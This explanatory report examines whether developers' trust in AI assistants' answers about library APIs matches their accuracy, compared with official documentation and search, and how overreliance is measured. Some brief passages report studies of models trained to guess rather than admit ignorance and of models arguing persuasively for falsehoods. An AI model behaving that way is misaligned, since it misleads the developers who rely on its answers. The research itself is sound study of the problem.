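# Developers' trust in AI answers compared with official documentation and search engines

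## Documentation, search engines and AI assistants as sources for developers

Software developers assemble much of a modern program from libraries (packages of code that other people maintain) and online services. They control both through APIs, which define the function names, arguments and settings that a program may use. Nobody remembers all of these, so developers regularly look them up. *Understanding Documentation Use Through Log Analysis* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that this takes a fifth of programmers' time.

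For years developers relied mainly on official documentation and search engines. Official documentation consists of the reference pages, guides and release notes that a software maker publishes and vouches for. Search engines lead to those pages and to the rest of the web, including forum threads, tutorials and bug reports. Developers can now also ask an AI assistant, a chatbot or coding tool that uses a large language model to answer in prose or code. Asking one is already almost as common as searching online, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) from Stack Overflow, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers.

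Three questions follow from this change:

1. Does developers' trust in AI answers match how often those answers are right?
2. Does it match better or worse than their trust in search results?
3. What can an organisation do to keep official documentation as its developers' primary reference?

Some of the best evidence goes against the hypothesis that people believe a fluent answer more readily than a page of links.

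### One question, four routes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a library that connects JavaScript programs to its cloud services. AWS calls version 3 "a major rewrite of version 2", and many settings have new names. Suppose a developer is moving a program to version 3 and wants to limit how long it waits for a connection. The setting was called `connectTimeout` in version 2, and the developer needs to find out what it is called now.

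AWS's official page, *Client constructors*, lists the settings by their version 2 names and gives the version 3 counterpart of each. For example, `connectTimeout` is now `connectionTimeout`, and it has moved from `httpOptions` to a `NodeHttpHandler` object that the developer passes to the client. AWS vouches for the answer, the source is obvious, and every entry has version labels but no date.

Official documentation can be wrong or incomplete. The same page matches the old `timeout`, a limit on the whole request, with `socketTimeout`. But Context7, a service that repackages documentation for AI assistants, describes `socketTimeout` as a limit on an idle connection and lists a separate `requestTimeout` for the full request. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) note in *LibEvoBench* that `torch.Size` was missing from the official documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, until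 July 2024, although it had been part of the library's public interface since its earliest releases.

A search can return the AWS page alongside other sources. One possible result is *AWS SDK v3 no retry on connection issue*, a GitHub bug report in which a user complains that in version 3 "there is no way to set connection timeout value". The official page now contradicts this. Another is a Stack Overflow thread in which the user ORcoder asks how to set a timeout in version 3. Someone replies with a link to upgrade instructions, warns of an "obvious typo" in the example there, and offers a shorter example after reading the library's source code.

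The search engine ranks these pages but does not guarantee their accuracy, and each author is responsible for his or her own post. The developer can see the name of the site, the votes on the thread, usually a date, and, in the bug report, the exact package version (3.289.0). The developer can use these details to tell outdated pages from current ones, though this takes work.

An unaided answer comes from the model's training alone, without looking anything up. The developer would probably get a sentence or two of explanation and a few lines of code. The code might contain `connectionTimeout` in the right place, `connectTimeout` under `httpOptions`, which was correct in version 2, or something like `connectTimeoutMs`, which appears nowhere in the AWS list. All three would look equally tidy. Nobody vouches for the answer, and it comes with no source or date that the developer can check. If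 it mentions a version, that can be wrong too.

The mistake may also stay hidden at first, because JavaScript generally raises no error over a setting that a library never reads. The program would run with the default timeout, and the developer would discover the mistake when a connection hung.

**Retrieval** means fetching pages, such as documentation, and giving them to the model before it answers. If the AWS list is among them, the model's input includes the correct name and the answer can link to the page. Although the maker vouches for the linked page, still nobody vouches for the answer's paraphrase of it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) broke the answers of four assistants into single claims and compared them with the pages behind them. At least 15 to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the assistant retrieved.

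Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested whether AI services fetch a fresh copy of a web page or reuse a stored one. They set up websites, hid unguessable codes in the pages, and asked the services questions about them. Services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies, and their answers could lag behind a changed page by 30 minutes to a day or more, with no sign of the copy's age. This delay could matter on the day of a release or an urgent correction, though it hardly matters for a setting renamed years ago. Perhaps more troubling for documentation, no service read content that appears only after the page runs JavaScript, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. An answer can therefore link to a page whose relevant part never reached the model.

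Even when a model receives the relevant documentation page, its code may still be wrong. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) breaks down 195 failures in which models had received the updated description of an interface. In 82 of them, the code did not reflect the description at all.

### How a model produces an answer, and why it can invent an interface

Engineers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well, rather than entering facts one by one. The resulting model is hard to inspect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes strategies spread over billions of computations for every word, and the company does not understand most of them.

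To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, adds it to the answer, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A model answering unaided does not consult the documentation at any step. If the answer so far ends in `connect`, version 2 code in the training text makes `Timeout` more likely to come next, while version 3 code makes `ionTimeout` more likely. The words "version 3" in the question should raise the probability of `ionTimeout`, but they don't guarantee it.

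Cipollone and colleagues tested AI models on 29 versions of three Python libraries and classified the wrong names in their output. Some names were real and current but belonged to a different function, some were "anachronistic", meaning that they existed only in another version of the library, and some had never existed. The models mostly confused real names and less often invented new ones, and a persistent share of the mistakes in arguments were anachronistic. Supplying the relevant documentation measurably improved results, but stating the required version brought no measurable improvement in any model family.

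Those models worked in a single step, without tools. A coding agent is an AI assistant that reads files, fetches pages, and writes and runs code over many steps, so it has more chances to catch an error. But an agent needs some signal that it should look something up, and an outdated call that still runs doesn't provide one.

Every model also has a training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that models may lack information about anything later. The gap between cut-off and release can now be quite short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cut-off of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5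 this is February 2025, although its training data run to July 2025, presumably because people had not yet written much about those last months. A library released just before the cut-off may therefore be in the training data but poorly covered.

A later cut-off would not settle the timeout question in any case, since both names are years old.

That leaves the names that never existed. Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this sort hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain them by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do duty as a judge, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would therefore make a good judge. Where the training data do not allow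 good judging, they do not allow reliable production either. Leaving out two correction terms that are usually small, the result is:

error rate in producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate in judging them

A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

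The name of a setting is partly predictable and partly arbitrary. Naming conventions narrow the options, but no rule dictates `connectionTimeout` over `connectTimeout`. Invented names should therefore be most common in AI answers about rarely mentioned settings. They should also look right, since they follow the same conventions as real names.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training, which could teach models to admit ignorance, often teaches them to guess instead because of how developers score them. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

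Anthropic's researchers found part of a mechanism that can lead one of their models to invent answers. According to VentureBeat, a default circuit makes the model decline questions, and features that respond to familiar subjects switch that circuit off. This can happen even when the model lacks the particular fact, and it then invents an answer. The examples concerned famous people. A question about an obscure setting in a popular library seems similar, but that is an extrapolation.

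Researchers disagree about how much of this engineers can fix. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the argument about scoring, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, and the finding that human raters, whose judgments shape later training, prefer answers that agree with them. Better tests should help if scoring is the main cause, but if the limit in the proof matters more in practice, users will always need a way to spot the remaining errors. The evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty is somewhat encouraging.

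### The merging of search engines and AI assistants

The four routes overlap in practice, because Google now puts an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, on the results page for many queries. Estimates of how many vary widely. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) recorded the browsing of 1,065 people in the United States in January and February 2026 and found summaries on about 42% of queries. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* cites the research firm SparkToro's figure of just over 20% for January to April. By July, two other firms put the share at 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The article adds that the share is higher for informational queries, a category that includes a developer's question about a timeout setting.

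So a developer who searches the web may well read a model's answer first, and perhaps nothing else. Agarwal and Sen hid the AI summaries from a random subset of participants. On queries that would trigger a summary, participants who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who could not. Pew Research Center found a similar gap in observational data, and users clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits. In the timeout example, the answer could come from the AWS page without the developer ever seeing the page's version labels.

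Google also offers AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine. Google says the service has more than a billion monthly users (PPC Land, 2026). *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode still accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb.

Amani and colleagues analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that web searches became more frequent over time on all four. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. When developers say they asked an AI assistant, the answer may therefore have been produced with or without a web search, depending on the product and the question.

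This makes older studies harder to interpret. Experiments from 2023 that compared a chatbot with Google typically tested answers from a model that could not search against a plain list of links. They can still be good evidence about how people respond to prose as opposed to links, but they are weaker evidence about the products developers use now. The interpretation of any such study depends on whether the model could search and whether the results page included an AI summary. Results also depend heavily on how "search" is defined, so *The New Shape of Search* (2026), which links people's use of assistants with their other browsing, recalculates its main results under four definitions of the word.

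### Trust, reliance and the primary reference

*Trust* is a person's belief that a source will be right, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is acting on what the source says, so they measure it by behaviour. Trust and reliance don't always match. For example, a developer with a low opinion of AI assistants may still paste in their code when a deadline is near.

*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, such as `connectTimeout` for version 3. *Underreliance* is rejecting a correct answer, for example by looking for an alternative to `connectionTimeout` when the assistant correctly suggested it. *Verification* is checking an answer against another source or by running or testing the code, and it helps prevent both.

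*Overtrust* is trust higher than the source's accuracy warrants. It shows in behaviour as overreliance, though a single case is weak evidence of overtrust, since anyone who uses a very good source will occasionally accept one of its rare mistakes. *Trust calibration* is how closely trust follows accuracy, both on average and from one answer to the next. If an assistant is right eight times in ten and a developer expects that, her trust is well calibrated on average. But if she is as confident in the two wrong answers as in the eight right ones, her trust is badly calibrated from answer to answer, and knowing the assistant's overall accuracy will not help her identify the wrong ones.

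"Primary reference" can mean the source that developers open first or the source that settles a disagreement, and official documentation can lose one role while keeping the other. In a survey by Stack Overflow (2026), experienced developers still went to technical documentation first, while people earlier in their careers were more likely to start with AI, and hardly anyone used AI alone. A team that always starts with an assistant but checks doubtful settings on the AWS page still uses documentation to settle disagreements. Developers can also start with documentation and settle the matter elsewhere. The person who answered ORcoder pointed to the upgrade instructions, found that the example in them was faulty, and went to the library's source code for the answer.

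## Why a fluent answer may be believed more than search results

Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction offer several reasons why a developer might accept an AI assistant's answer too readily instead of checking it. Most of these ideas predate chatbots. They support the hypothesis that people overtrust assistants more than search results only if they apply more strongly to an AI answer than to a page of links. People's general tendency to believe what they read, for example, doesn't support it, because that tendency applies to forum posts too.

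### Prose instead of a list

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information *processing fluency*, and people seem to treat it as a sign of truth. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, describe an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in black on white and others in hard-to-read yellow on white. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, regardless of whether they were true, but judged the yellow ones true at chance level. A common explanation, according to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that people have learned to associate fluency with truth. Unkelbach reversed the preference for easy-to-read statements by first training participants on material in which the hard-to-read ones tended to be true.

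Wording has a similar effect to font colour and is more relevant to technical prose. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, non-experts read arguments about medical issues, either full of technical terms or translated into familiar words. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgment, and had less desire to consult an expert, which for a developer is much like opening the official documentation.

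Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that polished writing used to be a fair sign of competence because it took education and effort, but people can now get it from a model with almost no effort. With no other signal to go on, their 81 participants gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratings show that participants couldn't tell the two apart, but not that fluency was the reason, since nobody rated a clumsily written version.

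Some evidence also counts against a simple fluency account. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), more than 600 participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer than human ones and read them faster, but rated the two about equally competent and trustworthy. People may also discount fluency when its cause is obvious, as *The Trajectory of Truth* suggests they do with statements that seem familiar only through repetition. A developer who knows that every AI answer reads smoothly might stop treating smoothness as a reason to believe one. If fluency does increase belief, people should be too ready to believe any clear text, including a well-written but outdated tutorial.

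A single answer also hides disagreement between sources. Martin Potthast, in *Conversational Search* (2020), calls this "the dilemma of the direct answer", in which users gain speed and convenience but risk errors and consider fewer possibilities. In the timeout example, a search might return both the bug report and the AWS page, and the contradiction would prompt a closer look. Someone who sees only one answer has no contradiction to notice. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Krisztian Balog, Johanne Trippas and colleagues found that users did not recognise factual errors in generated answers, although they noticed one-sidedness more easily. If this mechanism matters, search should help mainly on questions where the sources disagree, because ten pages that all repeat the same obsolete name would not reveal the error.

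### Missing cues, length and manner

Sundar (2008) proposed in *The MAIN Model* that interface features provide cues that trigger quick rules of thumb about credibility. Developers have plenty of these cues on forums. *It would work for me too* (2022) lists direct measures of a solution's quality, the discussion that led to it, and the identity of the people involved.

AI answers often lack such cues. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with assistants. Among answers containing something a user could check, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. None of the conversations is later than October 2025, and assistants have probably become better at showing links since then.

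People do not necessarily trust an answer more when it lacks cues such as sources, a date or a version. One participant in *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023) said that the absence of sources was exactly what made them sceptical. More likely, missing cues make current and outdated answers look alike, so people's trust in each answer matches its accuracy less closely. If so, adding a date and version should lower trust in outdated answers and raise it in current ones, perhaps without changing the average. The cues must also be reliable. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a finding by Meng and colleagues that votes, reputation scores and "accepted answer" marks have misled developers into using insecure code.

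Readers can also treat length as a sign of credibility. In the experiments of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the model wrote longer and more complex messages than the human persuaders. The paper links this style to the "confidence heuristic", people's tendency to assume that confident communicators are knowledgeable. This fits poorly with the fluency account, because complex sentences are usually harder to read.

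A long list of sources can also make an answer look complete. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 13 of 21 participants noticed that AI search tools listed sources that the answer didn't cite, and they trusted the tools less as a result. Extra sources may therefore make an answer look complete only to people who don't look closely.

People may trust a friendly, conversational answer more because they carry over habits from dealing with other people. *Teaming with Machines* summarises a long line of research on this idea, known as "computers are social actors". If the idea is right, an impersonal rewrite of the same answer would earn less trust. However, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 university students for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* and found that perceived expertise predicted trust but human-likeness did not. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea, because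 people don't always know what sways them.

### Automation bias and habit

Other explanations have little to do with prose. In *Trust in automation*, a review from the early 2000s, Lee and See argue that people base their trust in a system on how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. A developer can trust the AWS page partly because AWS makes the library and wants people to use it correctly. She has to judge an assistant mainly by its past performance. Lee and See note that trust based on only one of these can be volatile.

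They also distinguish overall calibration from resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how well a person's trust distinguishes more capable systems from less capable ones. *Specificity* is whether trust matches the system's ability at a particular function or moment. A developer whose trust is specific would rely on an assistant for JavaScript syntax but doubt its answers about last week's release.

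*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that the navigation system was faulty. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. A developer makes an error of omission when she doesn't check for a deprecation notice because the assistant didn't mention one.

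*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Complacency, a related problem, arises when people divide their attention among several tasks. These findings predict that developers, especially busy ones, will rely too much on a bare line of suggested code as well as on a fluent explanation. A search engine's ranking is automated too, so people who always take the top result may have the same bias.

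Habit can strengthen this effect. According to Lee and See, people usually have to rely on a system to find out how good it is. If it does well, they trust it more and watch it less, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. If a developer never notices an error, she counts the answer as correct. She should therefore be more likely to accept the same wrong answer after fifty correct ones. With search, her experience can be spread over many sites and authors, whereas an assistant's correct answers all build trust in one product.

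Bouyzourn and Birch's survey fits this account. Frequent ChatGPT users rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5, and infrequent users at 2.85. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. But a survey can't show whether using ChatGPT builds trust or whether students who already trust it use it more.

### When skipping the check makes sense

Accepting an answer unchecked can also be a sensible way to save time. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and an undetected error costs 60. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, checking pays when:

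*p* × 60 > 3, or *p* > 5%

If an assistant is right 98% of the time and each error wastes 60 minutes, a developer who skips the check loses an average of 1.2 minutes per question, less than the 3 minutes a check takes. Over 1,000 questions, however, 20 errors get through. If a visible source shortens the check to half a minute, checking saves time whenever the error rate is above 0.5/60, or about 0.8%. Checking every answer is then the better policy for this assistant, which is wrong 2% of the time.

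| Policy for 1,000 questions, 20 with wrong answers | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total minutes | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check nothing | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 20 |
| Check everything, 3 minutes each | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Check everything, half a minute each | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Check only the 100 riskiest answers, 3 minutes each | 300 | 300 | 600 | 5 |

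The calculation assumes that a check always finds the error, that fixing it takes no time, and that every undetected error wastes the same amount of time. It also assumes that the developer loses all of that time herself. If a colleague who has to repair the program later loses 50 of the 60 minutes, the developer's own threshold rises to 30%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of the same choice, treats the worker's interests separately from the institution's.

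Above all, the calculation depends on her knowing the chance of error for the question in front of her. In the hypothetical case in the last row of the table, 15 of the 20 errors fall among 100 questions about obscure or recently changed settings. A developer who can recognise those questions halves her total cost compared with checking nothing, but one who knows only the average error rate of 2% will check none of the answers.

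Even the average error rate is hard to learn. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a threshold, one has to check about 3 divided by that threshold answers and find them all correct. For a 5% threshold, that is 59 answers about the same kind of question. An assistant with 98% accuracy would get all 59 right only about 30% of the time.

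Lijo also allows for checks that miss errors. The chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If *q* is the error rate and *q*† is the rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, the best checking time is κ × ln(*q*/*q*†). The share of answers with an undetected error is then *q* × e^(−*V*/κ), which equals *q*† for any *q* above *q*†. A more accurate assistant therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the share of answers with undetected errors until its error rate falls below *q*†, when nobody should check its answers.

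The model also estimates how much time overtrust wastes. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, and missing one wastes ten hours. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, if the true rate is above about 8.5%. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers rather than people, so these figures are predictions about human workers.

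Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone, but not on easy ones. Explanations that were easier to check helped more, and a larger reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

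Instructions to be careful may do so little against automation bias because checking an answer still takes just as much effort. A link can reduce that effort if it leads quickly to a passage that settles the question. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, therefore advises buyers to ask whether an AI tool can detect its own errors and whether its citations can be traced, instead of asking how accurate it is.

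### Reasons to trust an assistant less

Some people distrust anything labelled as AI, even when it is accurate, which Zhang and colleagues call the "Transparency Penalty". Developers may react similarly to code. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers of proposed code changes said they started with less confidence when they believed AI had written the code. They also selected fewer signals as influencing their initial trust, an average of 3.76 compared with 4.33 for human-written changes. Such general suspicion can lower trust in both correct and incorrect code, so that developers rely on AI too little instead of too much.

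Experiencing errors should affect trust more selectively, but the effect varies widely. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how hallucinations had affected their trust. Among those who used language models, 49% reported no change, 20% a small decrease and 31% a large one. One respondent trusted an answer "100%" when a mistake was acceptable and "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. The stakes don't change how likely an answer is to be right, so this person was presumably describing how willing they were to rely on it.

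People also show some ability to resist false answers. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, participants followed a deceptive model less often over successive questions, but kept following a truthful one at a steady rate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pools 677 cases in which a participant and a model disagreed. The models prevailed 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing against it. This difference is real, but small if users are expected to spot false answers unaided.

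Developers can also guard against wrong answers by running the code. An invented function name usually produces an error message within seconds. This quick check may help explain why the students in Bouyzourn and Birch's survey trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising. Running the code works equally well as a check on code copied from a forum.

### Errors that running the code does not reveal

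A successful run shows that the code works under the conditions of that run. Official documentation also covers matters that such a run leaves untouched:

- Insecure settings often make code run more smoothly. In Python's Requests library, `verify=False` turns off the check that a server is what it claims to be. A connection that failed because of a bad certificate will then succeed.
- A deprecated function, one that the maker advises against and may later remove, generally keeps working until an upgrade. Some produce a warning, which is easy to miss among other output.
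- Limits appear only at scale. A request to list the files in Amazon's S3 storage service returns at most 1,000 at a time. Code that makes one request passes a test with ten files and silently leaves some out when there are 1,001.
- Licensing terms have no effect on execution. A library runs the same whether or not its licence permits the company's intended use.

The ignored timeout setting is another error of this kind. Tests can catch some of these errors, but a developer has to know about the limit to think of testing with 1,001 files, for example. The insecure answers on Stack Overflow show that search results don't always help either, although a comment or a competing answer may include a warning.

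### Predictions that would separate the mechanisms

An AI answer differs from a results page in its prose, the number of answers shown, the cues for judging reliability and the effort needed to check it. A study that only compares a chatbot with Google can therefore show that developers rely on one more than the other, but not why. To find the cause, researchers need to change one feature at a time and keep the content the same.

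Adding links to AI answers is a good way to test whether people respond to easier checking or to the appearance of support. If links help by making answers easier to check, overreliance should fall only when people open them. If links merely make an answer look well supported, trust should rise even among people who never click, and a link to an irrelevant page should raise it nearly as much as a link to a relevant one.

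Making the consequences of a mistake more serious would distinguish deliberate choice from more automatic effects. People who weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake should check more, as the maze solvers did when offered more money, while a pure fluency effect should hardly change. Changing who is said to have written an identical answer could also help. If people think a machine wrote it, automation bias should make them accept it more often, general distrust of AI should make them accept it less often, and the effect of fluency should stay the same.

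The effect of habit is harder to isolate, because a run of correct answers is also good evidence that an assistant is reliable. Researchers could give developers such a run and then tell them that the next questions concern a library released last week. Developers who had learned sensibly from the earlier answers would start checking at once, so continuing to accept answers unchecked would suggest habit.

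For developers, the most informative comparison may be between errors that make code fail and errors that don't. If developers rely mainly on running code to catch mistakes, they should notice invented names but miss insecure defaults, whichever source they used. If seeing code work also leads them to trust the source on questions that running code can't settle, overtrust should be greatest for security, deprecation, limits and licensing.

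## How overtrust is measured

Overtrust means trusting a source more than its accuracy justifies, so measuring it requires knowing both how much people trust or rely on the source and how often the source is right. Studies of developers often measure only the first. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found that software engineering papers rarely define trust, and that some equate it with the share of AI suggestions that developers accept. But developers sometimes accept code they don't trust, and a high acceptance rate is good if the suggestions are right.

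### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with several statements about a tool and averages their answers. In *What Needs Attention?*, Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025) used a four-statement version of an established scale in a survey of developers at GitHub and Microsoft, and analysed 238 responses. Answers to the four statements were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (the usual measure of consistency) of 0.86. Researchers generally look for 0.7 to 0.9.

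The researchers also validated a set of questions about the factors that affect developers' trust. These cover the quality of a tool's output, its practical value, its ease of use, and how well it keeps to the developer's goals. A question about whether the tool helps developers check its output would have been useful for studying overtrust, but the researchers dropped it because it didn't fit well into any of these groups.

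Questionnaires are cheap and work well for comparing groups or following one group over time. In this survey, trust scores also predicted whether developers intended to use AI tools. But a trust score of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 80%, so a questionnaire alone can't reveal overtrust. Questionnaire scores are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores and how often they followed an AI system's advice, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

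### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

To measure reliance, researchers can show people answers that they already know to be right or wrong, and record which ones people accept:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown

underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers shown

Suppose an AI assistant and a search engine each give the right answer to 80 of 100 questions. Assistant users accept 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones, while search users accept 68 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Each group then replaces half of its rejected answers with right ones.

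| Invented example, 100 questions | Assistant | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 15.6% | 10.5% |
| Right answers in the end | 81 | 80 |

Assistant users reject 10 answers and replace 5 of them with right ones, which gives them 81 right answers in total. Search users reject 24, replace 12 with right ones and end up with 80. Assistant users accept most of the wrong answers, while search users reject more than half of them but also reject three times as many right answers as assistant users do. Final accuracy does not show this difference because it is nearly the same for both groups. It is nevertheless the most common measure in the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*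 (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). Sixteen of them reported it, while 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance.

The near-tie also depends on how often people find a right answer after rejecting one. If they do so more than about 57% of the time, search users do better, and if they always do, search users reach 92 and assistant users 86. Scepticism therefore helps a developer with good documentation at hand more than one with nowhere else to look.

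Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use a different denominator, defining "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This number matters to a team that has to use those answers, but it depends heavily on the source's accuracy. If the assistant in the example were right 95 times instead of 80, and users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would drop from 15.6% to less than 4%.

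False trust and overreliance can move in opposite directions. Palod and colleagues showed participants exam problems with answers from an AI model, half of them wrong. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer lowered false trust from 47.3% to 43.9%. Yet their other figures imply that participants accepted more of the wrong answers, about 58% compared with 53% without the explanation. They also accepted many more right answers, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those they accepted. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, differences this small could be chance, but the two measures could diverge in the same way in a larger study.

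### Answers before and after advice

An accepted answer doesn't prove that the source persuaded anyone. A developer who already believed that the timeout setting was called `connectionTimeout` would have written it anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and let them revise. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

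relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Ideally, both measures equal 1. A developer who changes `connectTimeout` to `connectionTimeout` after the assistant correctly advises it raises the first measure. A developer who keeps `connectionTimeout` when the assistant suggests the old name, `connectTimeout`, raises the second.

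Schemmer and colleagues measured how 200 people relied on AI advice when judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's advice adopted right advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and rejected wrong advice in 71.9%, so their main problem was underreliance. Among those who also saw the words behind the AI's verdict highlighted, adoption of right advice was higher, at 38.9%, a statistically borderline difference, while rejection of wrong advice hardly changed. Trust ratings were nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in reliance.

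Reporting the two measures separately is safer than merging them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that in this design, when a person's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues leave out these cases, such as a developer who remembers `connectTimeout` from version 2 and gets the same obsolete name from the assistant. According to Raees and Papangelis, the older approach counts such a case as overreliance and a third school calls it "detrimental reliance", so rates from different studies may not be comparable. Developers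 also tend to ask because they have no answer yet, and making them commit to a guess first may make them cling to it.

Some studies use simpler before-and-after measures. The *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines, is the number of times people switch to the advice divided by the number of initial disagreements. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move towards the advice:

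weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a developer guesses that a default timeout is 10 seconds, the assistant suggests 30, and she settles on 25, the weight is 0.75. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so on their own they show influence rather than overreliance.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

Researchers can also ask people how likely they think each answer is to be right, in per cent. This puts trust on the same scale as accuracy:

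overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

If assistant users in the example were 90% confident on average, their overconfidence would be 10 percentage points. But an average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 70% confident in another 50, of which 45 are right. Her average confidence and the answers' accuracy are both 80%, so her overconfidence is zero, even though she trusts the less accurate answers more.

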